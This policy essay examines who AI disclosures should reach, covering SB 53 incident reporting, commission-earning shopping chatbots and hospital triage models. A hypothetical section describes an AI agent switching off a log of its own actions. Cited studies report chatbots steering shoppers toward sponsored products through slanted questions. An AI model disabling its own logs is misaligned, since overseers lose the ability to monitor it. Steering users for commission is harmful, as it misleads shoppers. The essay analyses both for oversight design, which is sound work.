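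But these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI agreed with its evaluators on the scope of their work, just as it had agreed on what the Hugging Face inquiry would leave out. Evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish harsh criticism, although METR's findings about OpenAI's monitoring show that they sometimes publish it anyway.

Redactions are reasonable when a report would reveal a security weakness or a trade secret, but a company could also use them to hide an embarrassing failure. Wijk and colleagues dealt with this by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. A law could require every evaluator to make such a statement. It could also give a regulator the full text, so that someone other than the company could judge whether each redaction was justified.

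### What the first official report may show

Nobody outside government and the companies knows how many incidents developers have reported to California, or whether they are sending their quarterly summaries. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's list of reports that the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature shows the first due on 1 January 2027 and none filed so far.

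If that report contains no incidents, it could mean that nothing serious enough to report happened, that developers failed to notice it, or that they decided the law didn't cover it. The report will be most useful if it also gives the number of companies that sent quarterly summaries, the number of reports from the public, and the number of incidents officials investigated. SB 53 doesn't require any of these figures, but publishing them would not identify a developer or reveal a trade secret.

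Keeping developers anonymous may limit what the state can say about individual incidents. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, so even a short description of an incident could let readers guess which one was involved. Officials may therefore leave out the details that other developers most need. They could still share those details by sending a fuller version to every frontier developer in confidence.

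## Choosing the audience for a new disclosure rule

Lawmakers drafting a disclosure rule have to choose its audience before they know how anyone will respond. They can narrow the choice by asking seven questions in order.

| Question | Why it matters | If the answer is discouraging |
|---|---|---|
| What action should change, and who can take it? | Workers warned that their plant would close could do little about it | Find a reader who can do something |
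| Does that person lack the fact now? | An AI label didn't protect people who already knew they were talking to an AI | Tell them something new |
| Is the choice still open when they learn it? | Payday borrowers used figures that reached them before their next loan | Move the disclosure earlier |
| Does the fact show in one case, or only across many? | A trooper who found five similar complaints connected GM's ignition switch to its air bags | Collect the cases in one place |
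| Can readers compare and check it? | New York inspectors differed so much that restaurant grades were unreliable | Set a standard test, or give an inspector access |
| Would publication cause harm or silence? | Danish aviation reports halved after the public gained access to them | Delay publication or limit who can read the details |
| Will the receiver act? | The FDA left surgical staplers in its lowest risk class despite thousands of hidden reports | Choose another receiver, or add one |

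People have a right to know some facts, such as whether they are talking to a machine, regardless of how they use them. For those facts, the questions only help a drafter decide who else needs to know.

Whether the receiver will act is especially hard to predict. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things to look for in a government body that receives safety reports. The body should be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, have the staff and legal power to respond, and be independent enough to use that power impartially.

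### Comparing a notice with a report

Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 harms a year, spread evenly, and a notice to users would prevent 3 percent of them, or 30. A report to an overseer would instead have a probability p of leading to a fix halfway through the year that prevents 80 percent of the harms from then on. That fix would prevent 400 of the 500 harms expected in the second half of the year. On average, the report would therefore prevent 400p harms that year, which is more than the notice would prevent if p is above 7.5 percent (30 ÷ 400).

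That bar is higher than it sounds, because several things have to go right. Suppose the developer has a 50 percent chance of noticing the fault and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of reporting it. Officials then have a 50 percent chance of picking out the report and a 60 percent chance of getting the fault fixed. The overall chance is 7.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6).

The result depends heavily on how well the notice works and how long the fix takes. This table shows how likely a fix must be for the report to prevent more harm than the notice within the year.

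| Harm the notice prevents | Fix after 3 months | Fix after 6 months | Fix after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 75% | The notice always wins |

The case for the report is stronger over a longer period because a fix keeps preventing harms. Over two years, the notice prevents 60 harms, while a fix made midway through the first year prevents 1,200 (400 in the first year and 800 in the second). The report therefore needs only a 5 percent chance of leading to such a fix to prevent as many harms, on average, as the notice.

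These averages don't show the difference in risk. If p is 10 percent, the report prevents 40 harms on average, but nine times out of ten it prevents none. A government worried about a single dangerous system might prefer the notice, which more dependably prevents 30. An overseer that receives reports about hundreds of systems can expect some of those reports to lead to fixes.

Lawmakers can often require both the notice and the report. With p at 10 percent, together they would prevent about 69 harms on average, almost as many as the sum of their separate figures. Choosing between them makes sense only if they compete for the same money or attention, or if one would become an excuse for not doing the other.

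### A shopping assistant that earns commission

Suppose a shopping chatbot earns commission on some of the products it recommends. Shoppers may not know about the commission and can easily buy something else, so disclosing it to them looks promising.

The evidence on warning users is discouraging. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue where a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Of the people using a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When people were warned beforehand and the books were labelled "Sponsored", the chatbot's figure was 55.5 percent, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The margins of error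 allow for a drop of about 12 points, but even that would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

Because Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. Sponsorship can cost shoppers more when the sponsored product is expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which AI models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored option 46.9 percent of the time on average. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the figure fell to 1 percent.

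A notice could therefore tell shoppers what to do: "This assistant earns commission on some flights. Ask it to compare them all in a table." Maier and colleagues tested models, so their result doesn't show how many shoppers would follow this advice. A rule could avoid this uncertainty by requiring the assistant to show the table without being asked.

A table won't help if the assistant has already steered the conversation through its questions. An assistant selling suitcases might ask how much weight matters because the sponsored case is the lightest, and never mention durability. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with 40 simulated shopping tasks, in 16 of which the sponsored product was the best. An AI model choosing for the shopper picked the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases after neutral questions and in 70 percent after questions designed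 to favour that product. The slanted questions made 12 choices worse and none better, though every choice stayed within the shopper's budget. These were simulations, so the effect on real people could be much smaller. But real shoppers would have trouble spotting the steering, because they see only the questions they are asked.

An overseer could detect commission steering by sending an AI assistant the same requests many times while changing which product pays commission. If the assistant recommended a suitcase in 40 percent of conversations without commission and 60 percent with it, the commission would have raised the recommendation rate by 20 percentage points. *TourMart* (2026) presents an audit tool that measures this steering in AI travel agents.

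Shoppers should still get a short notice, because they can fairly expect to know that the adviser profits from its advice. But most of the protection would have to come from the overseer's tests. The results would be easy to compare and fairly safe to publish, so review sites could use them too. If the tests showed that advisers across the industry were steering shoppers heavily, a ban on letting commission influence recommendations would probably work better than any disclosure.

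### A hospital buying a triage model

A triage model helps emergency staff decide which patients to see first. A patient with chest pain can't shop around for a better model, and a nurse has to use whatever the hospital bought. But the hospital's buyers can refuse a bad model, as long as they get the test results before signing the contract.

Hospitals also need results that apply to their own patients. Suppose a model identifies 95 percent of urgent patients under 70 but only 80 percent of those over 70. If a fifth of the urgent patients in the vendor's test were over 70, the vendor can truthfully advertise an overall rate of 92 percent. At a hospital where 60 percent of urgent patients are over 70, the rate would be 86 percent. The hospital would miss 14 urgent patients in every 100 instead of 8, and it could work this out only from separate figures for each age group.

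The United States is about to drop a disclosure requirement of this kind, partly because the information did not reach the right readers. Since January 2025, certified health-record software has had to include 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, such as its known risks and how the developer tested it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) wrote the rules and aimed the information at clinicians. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged them to tell hospital leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

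In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule that removes the requirement from 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, reports that ONC made the change partly because compliance was costly and clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for buying software and keeping it safe.

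Those commenters had a good point, because a card that nurses never open may still have stopped the hospital from buying a worse product. ONC would have had better evidence if it had counted how often hospitals rejected a tool, restricted its use or renegotiated a contract after reading a card. If hospitals rarely did any of these, removing the requirement would be easier to defend.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one who can interpret them. A legal requirement helps the small hospital most, particularly if it comes with a standard test that makes vendors' figures comparable.

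Buyers also need to know how a model performs after they install it. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84 percent. Clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. A hospital could keep a similar record of how often nurses overrule its triage model, and check whether they overrule it unusually often for some groups of patients.

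### An agent that switched off a log

Suppose that during an internal test, a developer's AI agent switches off a log of its own actions. An engineer notices and turns the log back on, and nobody is harmed.

Ordinary users couldn't act on this information. Other developers could check whether their own agents do the same, and an overseer could look for a shared cause if several companies reported it. Publishing the details straight away might show attackers how to evade the monitoring, and a public count for each company would penalise companies that test thoroughly.

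The overseer should therefore get the full record within days. Kolt and colleagues would also send near misses like this one to other developers and independent experts, but would send details of how companies train their models only to government. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. Government would know which company sent each report, but copies for other recipients could leave out the name.

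*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) suggests a similar division for models that companies use internally. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details. Developers would update their reports every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. One of the highest priorities would be to disclose which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond.

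Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because others can later hold the published record against them. That is too optimistic for this case, since outsiders might never learn of the log if the company didn't mention it. An evaluator with access to the company's systems would be a better safeguard than a written record.

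### Splitting one fact between audiences

The same fact can be useful to several audiences in different forms. In the triage example, the fact is that the model misses one in five urgent patients over 70.

| Audience | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse using the model | A line on the screen when a patient is over 70: "This score often misses urgent cases at this age" | Examine the patient again |
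| Hospital buying the model | Test results for each age group | Buy another model, or use this one only for younger patients |
| Overseer | Records of missed patients from every hospital that uses it | Find the cause and order a fix |
| Public | Each model's yearly miss rate by age group | Compare models and press hospitals or officials to act |

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes something similar for AI services that switch between models. The service would keep one record of what happened and show different parts of it to users, developers, administrators and auditors. A user might see "model changed" or "safety restriction applied", but not the exact threshold that triggered the restriction, because knowing it could help someone get around the restriction. The EU already divides documentation of general-purpose models between audiences.

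A company could give each audience the version of its disclosure that makes it look best. The triage vendor might show hospitals results from an easy test and send the overseer results from a harder one. To prevent this, a rule could require the company to use the same test results in every version and to send the overseer a copy of whatever it tells anyone else. The public version should also state what kind of information it leaves out.

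### Where published proposals disagree

For AI systems that make or influence decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, start with the public instead of asking who can act. In their view, the organisations using these systems act on the public's behalf but may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They therefore call public disclosure the "gold standard" and would normally add other audiences to it. They would limit disclosure to overseers only if publication would make the system much easier to cheat or discourage innovation.

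Their strongest argument is that the company asking for secrecy usually knows the most about whether publication would do harm, and has the most to gain from exaggerating it. A drafter can't simply take the company's word. The company should have to explain what harm would follow, who would cause it and how long the danger would last.

Cofone and Strandburg would also make organisations publish how often their systems make each kind of mistake, broken down by social group. An organisation that couldn't explain suspicious figures would have to disclose more, and having no figures would itself be grounds for suspicion. This works well for the triage model, which makes thousands of similar decisions. It wouldn't suit incidents like the switched-off log, because counts of them depend heavily on how thoroughly each developer tests.

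Other proposals would give users much more information. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a 2024 discussion in Singapore, Chen recommends telling users in plain language about an AI system's data, algorithms, capabilities and limits. Most shoppers couldn't use a description of an algorithm, and it might distract them from the line about commission. But the list also includes ways to give feedback and seek a remedy, which belong in almost any user notice because someone who has been harmed can use them immediately.

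Asking people what information they want is a reasonable start. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) found that users valued citations and sources more than policymakers or AI developers did. This fits the evidence that links to sources help people catch an AI's mistakes. But people may ask for information they would never use, so a survey can't replace testing what they do with it.

Until the risks are clearer, Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide what to publish and what to share privately. That may be unavoidable while disclosure is voluntary, but a law that did the same would let companies choose who sees information that might embarrass them.

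### When the questions conflict

The seven questions can point to different audiences. For example, the evidence that outsiders need to check a claim may also help attackers. An independent evaluator could then examine that evidence while it is still unsafe to publish. Lawmakers disagree on how much outside checking to require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI. All nine call for developers to publish a safety framework, sometimes in redacted form, but they differ on whether outside evaluators must test the models.

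Waiting for a clear pattern can also mean warning people too late. If a triage model misses three elderly patients in a week, that may be chance, and an overseer might need months of data to be sure. A hospital could meanwhile tell its nurses to double-check patients over 70. The warning takes little effort and is easy to withdraw, so it needs much less evidence than a recall.

The people best able to act on a disclosure sometimes have the least reason to. The company that runs the shopping assistant could quickly stop it from steering shoppers, but the company earns money from the steering. A drafter may do better to inform a less powerful audience that wants the steering stopped, such as rival shops that lose sales.

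Confidentiality involves the hardest trade-off, because it encourages people to report but makes it easier for officials to do nothing. Keeping reports confidential is hard to justify if the overseer can't publish figures showing that it acts on them.

### What to measure before and after

Before requiring a notice to users, a drafter should find out how many of them already know the fact to be disclosed and how many have a real alternative. Both are cheap to survey, and either could show that a notice is pointless. Before requiring reports to a regulator, the drafter should find out how many staff the regulator has and how long it took to act on earlier warnings. The drafter should also estimate the harm without relying on reports.

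Annual harm totals can't show whether a notice has a modest effect. If a system causes about 1,000 independent harms a year, the total will typically vary by about 32 from year to year through chance alone (the square root of 1,000). A notice that prevented 30 harms would be hard to distinguish from that variation, while a fix that prevented 400 would be obvious. Researchers should test the notice by showing it to some users at random and measuring what they do next, such as whether they check an answer or choose another product.

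After the rule takes effect, an overseer should track each reported fault from the day the developer notices it until it is fixed. Suppose a report to the overseer is better than a notice to users only if it has at least a 7.5 percent chance of leading to a fix in time. If none of the first 40 unrelated faults were fixed in time, the true chance would almost certainly be lower, because a 7.5 percent chance would produce 40 straight failures only about 4 percent of the time. The drafter could write a response to such failures into the law in advance, for instance by requiring companies to warn users directly if the overseer hasn't acted within six months.

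The drafter also needs to look for changes that improve the figures without reducing the harm, such as a vendor testing its triage model on younger patients. Applying the rule to some companies, ideally chosen at random, a year before the others would make these changes easier to detect and help separate the rule's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway.
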